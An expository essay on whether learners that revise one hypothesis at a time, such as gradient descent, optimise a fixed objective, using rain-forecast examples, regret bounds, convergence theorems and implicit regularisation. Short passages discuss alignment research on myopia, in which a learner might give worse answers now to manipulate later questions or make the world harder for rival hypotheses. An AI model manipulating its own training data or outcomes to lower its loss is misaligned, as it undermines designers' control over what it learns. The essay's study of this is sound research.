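# Whether a Learner That Revises One Hypothesis at a Time Optimises an Objective

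## What the question asks, and four meanings of "optimise"

Many learning algorithms keep one candidate solution and change it a little whenever new evidence arrives. The best known is gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern neural networks. Textbooks describe these algorithms as minimising something, usually a measure of error. Researchers in agent foundations, which studies what it means for a system to pursue a goal, ask whether that description is right and in which sense. Most of the evidence on this question comes from learning theory, the mathematics of learning algorithms. The learner may minimise the error measure that its designers wrote down, some other quantity that nobody wrote down, or no fixed quantity.

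Suppose a program publishes a number p each evening, the chance of rain tomorrow. The next day it moves p a tenth of the way toward 1 if it rained, or a tenth of the way toward 0 if it stayed dry. From 0.50, a wet day brings p to 0.55, and a dry day after that brings it to 0.495. The program has no list of alternatives and no stated goal, only this rule. Is it minimising anything?

In this case there is, as a short calculation shows. Let each forecast's score be half its squared error, ½(y − p)², where y is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The slope of this score with respect to p is −(y − p). The rule adds 0.1 × (y − p) to p, so each day's change is a small step against the slope. If each day has an independent 30 percent chance of rain, the average step from p is 0.1 × (0.3 − p). This is a downhill step on the fixed curve ½(0.3 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.3.

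The program in that calculation had one number to adjust, whereas a large network has billions. The bowl also had a single lowest point, and the forecast had no effect on the weather. Without these simplifications, the answer starts to depend on what "minimise" means.

### Hypotheses, losses and gradients

A *hypothesis* is one complete candidate predictor or policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In the rain program, each value of p is a hypothesis. In a neural network, a hypothesis is one setting of all the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The *loss* is a number that measures a hypothesis's errors, and lower is better. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each adjustable number.

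Gradient descent takes each adjustable number, subtracts its slope times a small step size, and repeats. *Local Search for Optimization*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard account: on a smooth function with a minimum, small enough steps lead to a local minimum, but steps that are too large may move the algorithm further and further away. In the rain program, the average step multiplies the distance from 0.3 by one minus the step size. A step size of 0.1 shrinks the distance by a tenth. A step size of 2.5 would multiply it by −1.5, so p would alternate between the two sides of 0.3 and move further away each time.

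A *local* minimum is a hypothesis at least as good as all its neighbours, and a *global* minimum is at least as good as every other hypothesis. The textbook points out that an algorithm that checks only neighbours may be unable to determine which it has reached. Restarting from random places helps, but guarantees finding a global minimum only if the restarts exhaust the whole space.

In practice nobody can compute the gradient of the true loss, because nobody has the full distribution of cases that the learner will meet. The usual workaround is stochastic gradient descent, which, as Towson University's *Gradient Descent* explains, replaces the true gradient at each step with the gradient on a random subset of the available data. The rain program is an extreme case, since each of its steps uses a single day. This sampling adds noise. If it rains on 30 percent of days and the step size is 0.1,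 p keeps fluctuating around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. So even in the most favourable example, "minimises" has to mean "minimises on average, with fluctuations that depend on the step size".

Hill-climbing is a related but cruder method that doesn't need slopes. Suppose the rain program has an archive of 100 days, 30 of them wet. At p = 0.50 the average loss over the archive is 0.125. The program tries 0.49, where the loss is about 0.123, and 0.51, where it is about 0.127. It moves to 0.49 and repeats the process until it reaches 0.30, where neither neighbouring value is better. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) describes backpropagation, the procedure that computes a network's gradient, as a computationally efficient way to do what hill-climbing does, which is to find small steps that improve the score.

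Gradient descent and hill-climbing are both forms of *single-hypothesis local search*, which keeps one hypothesis and repeatedly replaces it with a nearby one. A *many-hypothesis learner* keeps a weighted set of hypotheses and shifts weight among them. Suppose a second rain program holds three hypotheses, that the chance of rain is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal weight on each. Its forecast is their weighted average, 0.5. After a wet day, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by that hypothesis's chance of rain, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights become about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the forecast rises to 0.62. All three hypotheses remain in memory unchanged, and a run of dry days would shift weight back to the first.

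The single-number program went from 0.50 to 0.55 on the same wet day and stored no alternative estimates. Both programs' forecasts rise after rain and fall after drought, so they look similar from outside, but only the other program contains competing hypotheses.

### Four tests

The claim that a learner "optimises" a fixed quantity can mean at least four things, and it can be true of a learner in only some of these senses.

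A learner passes the **potential test** if its average update, at every hypothesis it could hold, is the negative gradient of one fixed function, called a *potential*. The rain program passes, with ½(0.3 − p)² as its potential. When a learner has only one adjustable number, the test rules out almost nothing, because integrating any continuous average update along the line and flipping the sign gives a potential. With two or more numbers, a smooth potential exists only if the influences are symmetric, meaning that a small rise in the first number changes the second number's average update by exactly as much as an equal rise in the second changes the first's.

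**The Lyapunov test.** A learner passes this test if some fixed function, called a *Lyapunov function*, falls along its path until it settles, whether or not the updates follow that function's gradient. Any learner that passes the potential test also passes this one if its steps are small and its noise is averaged out. A step of size η down the gradient of a potential lowers the potential by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient, with an error of order η², so the potential falls when η is small enough.

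The converse fails. Suppose a learner holds two numbers, a and b, and each update adds 0.1 × (−a − b) to a and 0.1 × (a − b) to b. From the point (1, 0) the learner moves to (0.9, 0.1). Its squared distance from the origin drops from 1 to 0.82, and every later step multiplies that squared distance by 0.82, so squared distance is a Lyapunov function. But raising b by 1 lowers a's update by 0.1, while raising a by 1 raises b's update by 0.1. These two effects would be equal if the updates were the gradient of a function, so no such function exists. The learner spirals inward, whereas gradient descent on the squared distance would go straight to the origin.

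Passing the Lyapunov test can also mean very little. For any noise-free learner that comes within some small distance of a resting point, the number of steps left to get there from each hypothesis is a Lyapunov function, because it falls by one at every step. But this function is useless, since the only general way to compute it is to run the learner and count. A Lyapunov function is informative when someone can write it down before running the learner.

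**The regret test.** *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis judged on the same outcomes. A learner passes the test if its regret has a bound that grows more slowly than the number of days, so that regret per day shrinks toward zero whatever the weather. For example, suppose the single-number program starts at 0.50 and four days are wet, wet, dry, wet. Its losses total about 0.51. The best fixed forecast in hindsight, 0.75, would have lost 0.375, so the regret is about 0.14.

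The rain program can meet it, and the proof takes a few lines. Let u be any fixed forecast and η the step size. Squaring the distance from u after an update gives

(new p − u)² = (p − u)² − 2η(p − y)(p − u) + η²(p − y)².

Because the curve of the half-squared error bends upward, the program's loss on a given day exceeds u's loss by at most (p − y)(p − u). Rearranging the equation to isolate that product and summing over T days cancels all the squared distances except the first and last. Since every quantity lies between 0 and 1, total regret is at most 1/(2η) + ηT/2. Choosing η = 1/√T makes this bound √T. Over 10,000 days, with a step size of 0.01, the program's regret is at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per day. The bound requires no assumption about the climate, so it holds even for weather that never settles into a pattern, in which case p may never settle either.

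A regret guarantee is therefore different from the existence of a potential. It doesn't establish whether the learner settles on a hypothesis, or which one. A potential, in turn, doesn't guarantee low regret. A learner can descend a potential into a shallow local minimum and get stuck there, and if a much better hypothesis exists elsewhere, its regret grows by the same amount every day. Learners that keep many hypotheses also do well when judged by regret. For example, the three-hypothesis program can be scored by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total loss never exceeds that of its best hypothesis by more than the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, because it assigned the whole record at least a third of the probability that the best hypothesis did.

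A learner passes the **prediction test** if knowing the quantity lets an observer predict what it will learn. Most people want "optimise" to mean this when they apply the word to a trained system, and none of the other three tests guarantees it.

Here is a learner that passes those three and fails this one. A rain program reads a barometer and a hygrometer, each of which shows 1 for "rain likely" or 0 for "rain unlikely". The forecast is v times the first reading plus w times the second. In the training record the two instruments always agree; rain follows a reading of 1 on 60 percent of occasions and never follows a reading of 0. The loss is then lowest when v + w = 0.6, and gradient descent finds that sum. But the two weights get identical updates, so the difference between them never changes from its starting value. Started at v = 0 and w = 0, the program ends near 0.3 and 0.3. Started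 at 0.4 and 0, it ends near 0.5 and 0.1. Both versions have reached the global minimum. Then comes the first day on which the barometer shows 1 and the hygrometer shows 0, and one version forecasts 0.3 while the other forecasts 0.5. The loss function, known exactly and minimised as far as it will go, does not say which. (The starting point does, which is a hint that some other quantity might do better.)

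Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the same gap on a larger scale in its account of a "behavioral selection model". People disagree about what motivations reinforcement learning, which trains a system on reward, will produce in a powerful AI. Some expect a mixture of context-dependent habits, and others expect a nearly arbitrary long-term goal. Yet a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that score highly in training. If that is right, the reward rules out motivations that lead to low scores but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones the system will have.

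### Selection and control

Part of the confusion comes from the word "optimise", which covers two rather different activities. Demski, who works in agent foundations, distinguishes them in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He starts with a measure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that rates the power of an optimising process by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objects that "space of possibilities" means two things.

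His example of *selection* is simulated annealing, a search that proposes random changes to a candidate and accepts them more selectively as it goes on. The search builds and scores one candidate, then tries another. No trial affects the score of a later one, and only the final output matters. His example of *control* is a heat-seeking missile. Each adjustment of its fins affects where it can still go, and it flies only once, so it can't try two flights and keep the better one.

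Selection and control have to be measured differently. An observer can compare a selection process's output with a candidate drawn at random, because the candidates and the scoring rule are explicit. To measure a controller, the observer has to decide what would have happened on flights that never took place, and what an unguided flight would look like for comparison. A controller may also have no part that represents its target. Demski mentions plants, which achieve complicated things without one.

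He tries several ways of making the line between selection and control precise and finds a counterexample to each. One proposal is that selection requires perfect feedback. But stochastic gradient descent gets noisy feedback and he still counts it as selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another is that control requires early choices to change the value of later ones. His counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown but unchanging odds. Pulling one lever does nothing to the others, but he thinks this is a control problem because every pull wins or loses money. The definition he likes best is that selection is offline, with only the end result counting, and control is online, with every output counting. But evolution runs online and is about as clear a case of selection as exists. By the end he suspects that the distinction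 applies to kinds of analysis at least as much as to kinds of system.

Demski classes single-hypothesis local search as selection, though he compares it to "using a controller within a smart search". Every hypothesis remains available at all times, but the algorithm limits itself to a short list of neighbours. Choosing well from that list is a small control problem, because each evaluation takes computing time and a poor choice wastes it.

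That seems fair to hill-climbing, which tries neighbours and rejects the worse ones, but it fits gradient descent less well. Offline, with a fixed set of data, all the conditions for selection hold, since an engineer could reload yesterday's weights, score any two settings on the same data and keep the better one. Gradient descent instead measures the slope at its single current hypothesis and moves. It never tries out the possible directions, even if one calls them "candidates" and the slope their "score". As the two-instrument program showed, where the learner ends can also depend on where it began, which is more like following a path than choosing among candidates.

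Whether an update rule is a search method or a controller can also depend on how it is used. The single-number rain program searches for a good forecast when it runs over an archive. If it publishes a forecast every evening, it is a controller, because people plan around each forecast and no one can take it back. Demski remarks that engineers would hesitate to run stochastic gradient descent on a live website, because performance can drop sharply for a while before it improves, though such a drop is acceptable in a training run.

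*The Credit Assignment Problem* connects this to whether there is a quantity to optimise. Offline, the designer can treat the total loss over all the data as a function of the hypothesis. Online, no such function is available, because later outcomes have yet to arrive and may depend on what the learner does. Prediction avoids part of this difficulty, because each outcome shows directly which way the forecast should have moved. The regret test avoids the rest by assuming that the outcomes would have been the same whatever the learner had predicted. That assumption is harmless for forecasts of rain, but much less so for forecasts that people act on.

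### How the question arose

In his September 2019 post *Partial Agency*, Demski took up an idea that two fellow AI alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Scott Garrabrant, had been calling "myopia" and "stop-gradients" respectively. A *myopic* learner or policy ignores the effect of its present output on later results. A *stop-gradient* treats one path by which a parameter affects the loss as constant when computing the update. Demski called the idea "directionality", and gave the example that when a belief and the world disagree, we expect a good predictor to change the belief.

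Demski considers a network that learns from questions with known answers. Suppose a slightly worse answer now would make a later question much easier. The update for the present question penalises the worse answer. The update for the later question strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it well, and gives no special credit to the part that made it easy. So training tends not to strengthen this manipulation, even where it would lower total error. He concludes that a supervised learner "doesn't exactly minimize prediction error", and asks how to revise the idea of "optimizing a function" so that this looks natural.

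He offered all this tentatively. *Partial Agency* is labelled "very rough intuitions", and *The Credit Assignment Problem*, which followed in November, is labelled "slightly crazy". Both contain informal arguments but no theorems or experiments, and he listed as an open question whether the claim about supervised learning could be formalised. Between the two, he tried to define myopia in game-theoretic terms, as a case where each decision uses different weights for future rewards and no single quantity covers them all.

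The distinction between one hypothesis and many entered the discussion through a comparison of how learning methods update. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes Bayesian methods as adding weight to the hypotheses that would have predicted what happened, and gradient methods as moving a single hypothesis toward what happened. In February 2020 Demski argued that Bayesian hypotheses able to influence events could benefit from making the world harder for competing hypotheses to predict. He warned that the argument might not apply to gradient descent, which has only one hypothesis and so, apparently, no competitors.

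## The case that it optimises its loss

The simplest answer is that gradient descent optimises the loss its designers wrote down. The case for this is strongest when the learner cannot affect its data. For example, the rain program's forecasts do not change the weather, and an image network's outputs do not change the labels on its training photographs. When this condition holds, the calculation for the single-number rain program also applies to a network with billions of weights.

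### The average step

Let w stand for a hypothesis, z for one case (a labelled photograph, say) and ℓ(w, z) for the loss of w on that case. A source produces each case z with probability P(z), so the expected loss of w is the weighted sum F(w) = Σ P(z) ℓ(w, z). Stochastic gradient descent takes one case and moves w by −η∇ℓ(w, z), where η is the step size and ∇ marks a gradient. Averaged over everything the source might have produced, the move is

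−η Σ P(z) ∇ℓ(w, z) = −η∇F(w).

This holds because the slope of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the slopes, provided that the weights P(z) do not change with w. At every hypothesis, the average update is therefore the negative gradient of one fixed function, η times the expected loss. The learner passes the potential test in any number of dimensions, and the potential comes from the designers' own loss. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, gives the same result for sources with infinitely many possible cases, under conditions that bound the average size of the losses and gradients.

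The argument also needs each new case to be independent of the current hypothesis, and this determines which loss the learner descends. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes the expected risk, the average loss over everything the source could produce, from the empirical risk, the average loss over the collected cases. In one pass over fresh data, w is set before the next case arrives, so the average step descends the expected risk. On a second pass, w already depends on the cases still to come, so the argument no longer applies to the expected risk. It still applies to the empirical risk if the program picks at random from the N stored cases, because each case then has probability 1/N and the average step descends the average loss over all N.

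Suppose it rains on 35 percent of days in the long run, but an archive of 100 days contains only 30 wet ones. A rain program that rereads the archive settles around 0.30, and one that reads an endless supply of fresh days settles around 0.35. The difference hardly matters here, because under half the squared error, the expected loss on fresh days is only 0.00125 a day higher for a forecast of 0.30 than for 0.35. Weissmann gives a general limit. The expected loss of the hypothesis that does best on the sample exceeds the lowest possible expected loss by at most twice the largest gap, over all hypotheses, between loss on the sample and loss on the source. That gap can be large for a network flexible enough to memorise its whole sample, so such a network may do far worse than the rain program.

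### From one step to many

Knowing the average direction is not enough to show progress, because a step can overshoot. The usual remedy is to limit how fast the slope can change. A loss is L-smooth if the gradients at any two hypotheses differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose the learner moves from w by a displacement d, whose length is ‖d‖. At a fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖d‖. Adding up the slope along the whole move gives

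F(w + d) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

The middle term on the right is the change in loss if the slope stayed constant, and the last term is the most that a changing slope could add. Gradient descent on the full loss uses d = −η∇F(w). Substituting this produces the descent inequality:

F(new w) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(w)‖².

For any step size below 2/L, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. In the rain program L is 1, so the limit is 2, which is why a step size of 0.1 brought the forecast closer to 0.3 and a step size of 2.5 drove it away. (Engineers often train networks with steps too large for this inequality, and the loss then rises on some steps while falling over longer stretches.)

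The inequality also limits how long the gradient can stay large. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L). The drops over T steps cannot add up to more than Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, so the average squared length of the gradient is at most 2LΔ/T. If L is 10, Δ is 2 and the learner takes 10,000 steps, this average is at most 0.004, and at some point the gradient is no longer than about 0.063. Halving this bound on the length takes four times as many steps.

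Noise weakens the guarantee. Suppose the single-case gradients scatter around the true one with variance σ². The expected loss after a step then has an extra term of at most Lη²σ²/2, and for η up to 1/L the bound on the average squared gradient becomes

2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second does not, just as the rain program kept fluctuating around 0.3. If the designer knows T in advance and makes η proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink like 1/√T. The designer can also reduce the step size during training. Weissmann's usual conditions are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The learner can then travel any distance while the accumulated noise stays limited.

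### Stopping short of the minimum

These results show that the learner reaches a point where the slope of the loss is nearly zero. That point could be a global minimum, but it could also be a shallow local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A critic can object that a process that stops at such points is only going downhill, which is less than optimising.

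Saddle points are the smaller problem. Suppose a program forecasts the product a × b of its two adjustable numbers, and the outcome is always 1. At a = 0 and b = 0, both slopes of the loss are zero, although the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5 and could be zero. A program that starts near this point with b exactly equal to −a moves toward it and never escapes. From any other start nearby, the sum a + b grows by about a tenth at each step if the step size is 0.1. Starting at 0.1 and −0.099, the program needs roughly 75 steps to bring the sum from 0.001 to 1, after which its forecast approaches 1. Weissmann reports that, in general, gradient descent with random starting points and small enough steps avoids saddles of this kind with probability one. The theorem doesn't limit how long the escape takes. In the example, starting a thousand times closer to the line b = −a makes it take about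 twice as long.

Local minima cause more trouble. Weissmann proves a "capture theorem" for gradient descent. If the loss keeps falling and the descent comes close enough to an isolated local minimum, it never leaves, however much lower the loss is elsewhere. The same thing happens in discrete search. The lecture slides *Greedy Local Search* use the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other, with the number of attacking pairs as the loss. One of their boards has only one attacking pair, but it is a local minimum, because moving any single queen within its column doesn't lower the count.

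Ordinary usage allows us to call a search that gets from 17 pairs to 1 and stops there an optimiser. If optimising required reaching the optimum, neither evolution nor a chess program that sometimes misses the best move would qualify. But if it doesn't, a learner stuck far above the minimum loss counts as optimising just as much as one stuck barely above it. "It optimises its loss" then describes the direction in which the learner changes, but not how good the result is. For neural networks, the importance of the objection that learners stop short of the minimum depends on how high the loss is where they stop.

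### Global minima in large networks

A small gradient would be enough if it could occur only near the lowest loss. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition ensures this by requiring the squared length of the gradient to be at least 2μ times the excess loss, for some fixed positive μ. Weissmann shows that gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1/L then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ at each step, so the excess shrinks geometrically. This holds even if the loss isn't convex.

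Whether a network satisfies something similar depends on how its outputs respond to its weights. For squared error on N training cases, let r be the list of all the errors, and let J be the table of slopes of every output on every case with respect to every weight. The gradient of the average loss is Jᵀr/N, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The gradient is zero only if all the errors are zero or if no small change in the weights can reduce some pattern of errors. The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ measures how far the network is from the second situation. While this eigenvalue stays positive, the learner cannot stop at a hypothesis with errors left to correct.

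Early convergence proofs kept this eigenvalue positive by making the network so wide that its weights barely moved during training. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) objects that such networks behave like linear models and don't meaningfully learn features, or new internal representations of their inputs. Wang's own theorem allows the weights to move. It shows that from almost every starting point, gradient descent with suitable step sizes gets close to a stationary point, a hypothesis where the gradient is zero. The result covers some multi-layer transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but it requires one layer to be wider than the number of training cases times the number of outputs. With a million cases and a thousand outputs, that layer would need more than a billion units.

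Even then, Wang says that the learner is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum. Every stationary point outside an exceptional set of zero volume is a global minimum, and the learner avoids that set at every step. But it may approach the set in the limit, as the eigenvalue shrinks toward zero. For example, if the first step removes a quarter of the loss, the next a ninth of what remains, the next a sixteenth, and so on, every step reduces the loss, but half of the original loss is never removed.

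Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use noise to prevent this in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They study an idealised learner that moves continuously down the gradient. Random jitter, equally strong in every direction, disturbs all the weights, and a weak pull draws them toward zero. They prove that the expected training loss falls exponentially to a finite floor. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise is eventually removed. Their main theorem covers networks with a single output, trained under squared error, and requires the width to grow at least with the square of the number of training cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem does not directly describe ordinary training, where the noise comes from sampling the data and is not equally strong in every direction.

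Other researchers let the width go to infinity and describe the network by the distribution of its units. Petit and Poon (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, do this for models with one hidden layer and for layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information across positions. They do not prove that training converges, but they prove that every distribution other than a global minimum is unstable, so if training does converge, it converges to a global minimum.

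The loss of such an infinitely wide network is a convex function of the distribution, but this does not show that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its values, so blending any distribution with a better one lowers the loss. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that gradient descent does not blend distributions. Each unit moves continuously through its possible settings, and units "certainly do not teleport" to where the better distribution has them.

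None of these theorems covers a network of practical size, trained in the ordinary way on a large data set. In practice, gradient descent often finds global minima of the training loss, which Petit and Poon call surprising. A squared-error loss of zero is known to be a global minimum without any theorem, because the loss cannot go lower. The same check doesn't work for a language model that trains in one pass over fresh text. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have a positive loss, and nobody knows exactly what that loss is.

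### Online learning with one hypothesis

The argument so far relies on a fixed source or a fixed sample. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, dropped both assumptions. In each round the learner chooses a point from a known convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and only then sees that round's loss function. The loss functions must be convex but can otherwise be unrelated. According to the summary in *Online Convex Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005), gradient descent's total loss over n rounds exceeds that of the best single decision in hindsight by only the order of √n.

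The algorithm stores one hypothesis. After round t it computes g, the gradient of that round's loss at its current hypothesis w, and moves to w − ηg. If this lies outside the allowed set, the algorithm projects it back, meaning that it takes the nearest allowed point. The proof extends the rain program's regret calculation to any number of dimensions. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside it, so the earlier expansion of the squared distance to a fixed hypothesis u still holds as an upper bound. Together with the convexity of the loss, it gives

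ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ g·(w − u) ≤ (‖w − u‖² − ‖new w − u‖²)/(2η) + η‖g‖²/2.

When we sum over T rounds, the intermediate distances cancel, as before. If the set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than G, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of DG√T. *Optimized projection-free algorithms for online learning* (2025) states the bound in this form.

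For a forecast between 0 and 1 under squared error, (y − p)², the diameter is 1 and the gradient, 2(p − y), is at most 2 in size. Over 10,000 days the regret is therefore at most 1 × 2 × √10,000 = 200, or 0.02 a day. The step size is 1/200, which moves the forecast a hundredth of the way toward the outcome each day. This is the same program that earlier had a regret of at most 100, and the bound doubles only because the loss is now the whole squared error instead of half of it. If 3,000 of the days are wet, in any order, the best fixed forecast is 0.3, with a total loss of 2,100, so the program's total loss is at most 2,300.

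A designer who doesn't know T in advance can use the step size D/(G√t) in round t, which raises the bound to (3/2)DG√T, or 300 in this example. *Optimization of Cryptocurrency Miners' Participation in Ancillary Service Markets* (2023) applies this version to miners who offer services to the electricity grid. According to an exercise in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), for every online learner some sequence of convex losses forces regret of at least order √T, so no learner can guarantee a better rate in general.

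### Comparison with a mixture of experts

Suppose a many-hypothesis learner faces the same 10,000 days with 101 "experts", each with a fixed forecast of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. It weights each expert by an exponentially decreasing function of that expert's total loss so far and publishes the weighted average of their forecasts. *Introduction to Online Optimization* (Bubeck, 2011) covers this method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster. For N experts over T days, with losses between 0 and 1, the standard guarantee is a regret of at most √((T/2) ln N) against the best expert. Here the bound is about 152, compared with 200 for the single hypothesis.

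Taking the strong curvature of squared error into account greatly improves both figures. Suppose the mixture multiplies each expert's weight by e raised to minus half that expert's loss. For forecasts between 0 and 1, the same factor computed from the mixture's loss on any day is then at least the weighted average of the experts' factors. Multiplying over all days shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most 2 ln 101, or about 9.2. The best expert is within 0.005 of the best fixed forecast, which adds at most 0.25 to this gap over the whole period.

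A learner with a single hypothesis gains as much by taking smaller steps. *Logarithmic regret algorithms for online convex optimization* (Hazan, Agarwal and Kale, 2007) studies losses for which regret grows only with the logarithm of T. For squared error, a suitable step size in round t is 1/(2t). The forecast then moves 1/t of the way toward the latest outcome, so it always equals the fraction of wet days so far. The curvature of squared error cancels the distance terms in Zinkevich's sum, leaving at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8. In this problem, storing 101 alternatives gains almost nothing over storing one running average.

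With more adjustable numbers, the mixture needs far more memory. A grid of 101 values for each of ten numbers contains about 10²⁰ experts. The regret bound rises only tenfold, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, but no computer could store all the weights, whereas gradient descent stores only ten numbers.

The mixture's regret guarantee, however, holds for any experts, even 101 different neural networks, because it needs the loss to be convex only in the published forecast. Zinkevich's proof for gradient descent needs the loss to be convex in everything the learner adjusts, and a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. So gradient descent's regret guarantee does not extend to the networks that most people want to explain.

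### Whether following a slope counts as selection

A critic could still use Demski's distinction to argue that if optimising means selecting among candidates, a learner that merely follows the slope of its loss does not optimise, however low that loss ends up.

A learner that holds one hypothesis at a time can still compare all nearby steps at once by using the gradient. For a small displacement d, the predicted change in loss is ∇F(w)·d, so one gradient gives a score for every possible d. Weissmann uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that no displacement of length ε has a predicted change below −ε‖∇F(w)‖, and that the displacement pointing straight against the gradient attains this value. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the step has length 0.1, the best displacement is (−0.06, −0.08), with a predicted change of −0.5. A hill-climber that adjusts one number at a time could achieve only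 −0.4. It would also have to test each number separately, up and down, which means two billion trials for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as a few trials.

This answer works well for small steps, but the scores are predictions. The descent inequality limits their error to (L/2)‖d‖², and in stochastic gradient descent they cover only the cases in the current batch. They also depend on how the designer measures distance, so the loss alone does not determine the "best nearby step". Suppose an engineer rewrites the network with the gradient (3, 4) so that its first weight is ten times some new adjustable number. The network computes what it did before, but its gradient is now (30, 4), and a step changes the first weight 75 times as much as the second, whereas in the original version the first weight changed less than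 the second. Weissmann notes that many widely used methods scale each coordinate separately, which likewise changes which step is best.

For convex losses, the inequality ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ g·(w − u) holds for every u in the set, where g is the gradient at the learner's decision w. One gradient therefore limits how much better any alternative could have done in that round, so the regret bound covers all alternatives even though the learner tried none of them. Flaxman and colleagues showed that the learner doesn't need to see the gradient. If each round reveals only the loss of the learner's decision, the learner can approximate the gradient from that one number and keep its expected regret over n rounds to the order of n^(3/4).

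A deep network's loss is not convex, so the gradient gives no reliable information about distant hypotheses. Gradient descent selects among small changes to the current network. The mathematics does not support the claim that it selects among whole networks.

### Outcomes that do not depend on the hypothesis

All of these results assume that the outcomes would have been the same whatever hypothesis the learner held. The calculation of the average step kept P(z) fixed while w varied. If P(z) changed with w, the gradient of the expected loss would have a second term for the effect of w on which cases arrive, which the update −η∇ℓ(w, z) omits. The descent inequality compares values of one function F, so it too needs a source that does not change with the hypothesis. Zinkevich's losses may vary arbitrarily from round to round, but the proof measures u's loss on the outcomes that occurred while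 the learner was using w. If u would have brought about different outcomes, low regret does not imply low policy regret, which measures u's loss on those outcomes.

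## The case that it optimises a different quantity

In the rain program with two instruments, a whole line of weight settings reached the lowest loss, so the loss alone did not determine where training would end. The program updates both weights equally, which moves it at right angles to that line, so it stops at the point on the line nearest to its start. Among the hypotheses with the lowest loss, it therefore minimises a second quantity, the distance from its starting weights. Anyone who knows the loss and the starting weights can predict the endpoint without running the program.

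Engineers often add a penalty, called a regulariser, to a loss so that training favours some hypotheses over others. The rain program has no regulariser, but its update rule has the same effect, which researchers call *implicit regularisation*. Those who hold that real training optimises a different quantity think this also happens in large networks, where training minimises the loss plus whatever the update rule contributes.

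### The effect of finite steps

Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent that moves continuously down the slope. Gradient descent takes a straight step, and by the end of the step the slope has changed. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), Barrett and Dherin looked for the continuous path that passes through the points where gradient descent lands.

Let g be the gradient of the loss F, and let H be the Hessian, the table of slopes of the gradient. Suppose the path they want has velocity −g + ηc, where η is the step size and c is an unknown correction. Over a time η, the path covers η times its velocity, plus η²/2 times the rate at which its velocity changes. To leading order that rate is Hg, so the total displacement is

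−ηg + η²(c + ½Hg).

Gradient descent moves by exactly −ηg. The two agree to this order if c = −½Hg, and Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖². The corrected path is therefore the gradient flow of a modified loss,

F(w) + (η/4)‖∇F(w)‖².

After one step, this flow differs from the gradient descent iterate by order η³, whereas the flow of the original loss differs by order η².

On the loss F(x) = x²/2, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 at each step. A flow with decay rate c multiplies x by e^(−0.1c) in the same time, so it matches gradient descent when c is −ln(0.9)/0.1, or about 1.054. The gradient flow on F has a rate of 1, while the flow on the modified loss, x²/2 + 0.025x², has a rate of 1.05. After ten steps from x = 1, gradient descent is at 0.349, the flow on the modified loss is at 0.350 and the flow on F is at 0.368.

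All three paths end at zero here, so the correction changes only the speed, but in other cases it can also change where the path ends. For example, a program that forecasts a × b when the outcome is always 1 has a whole curve of minima where ab = 1. From a = 3 and b = −1, gradient flow ends near (2.85, 0.35), but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 ends near (2.62, 0.38). Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where r = 1 − ab is the current error. The modified loss for this program is the original loss times 1 + (η/2)(a² + b²), so it penalises a large a² + b², and gradient descent does end with a smaller a² + b² than gradient flow. With a step this large, though, the first-order correction accounts for less than half of the shift.

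Barrett and Dherin studied the same kind of two-number model and found that larger steps led to minima with smaller weights. In image classifiers, larger steps were associated with smaller gradients and higher accuracy on new images. Because step size also affects training in other ways, they ran a control that added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the accuracy of an image network, which supports the idea that the penalty itself helps.

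The modified loss has the same global minima as the original, because the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Local minima also remain local minima, so the correction doesn't help a learner escape them. The approximation also needs small steps. For F(x) = x²/2, any step size between 1 and 2 makes gradient descent jump back and forth across zero as it converges. No flow along a line can do that, because it would have to pass through zero, where it stops.

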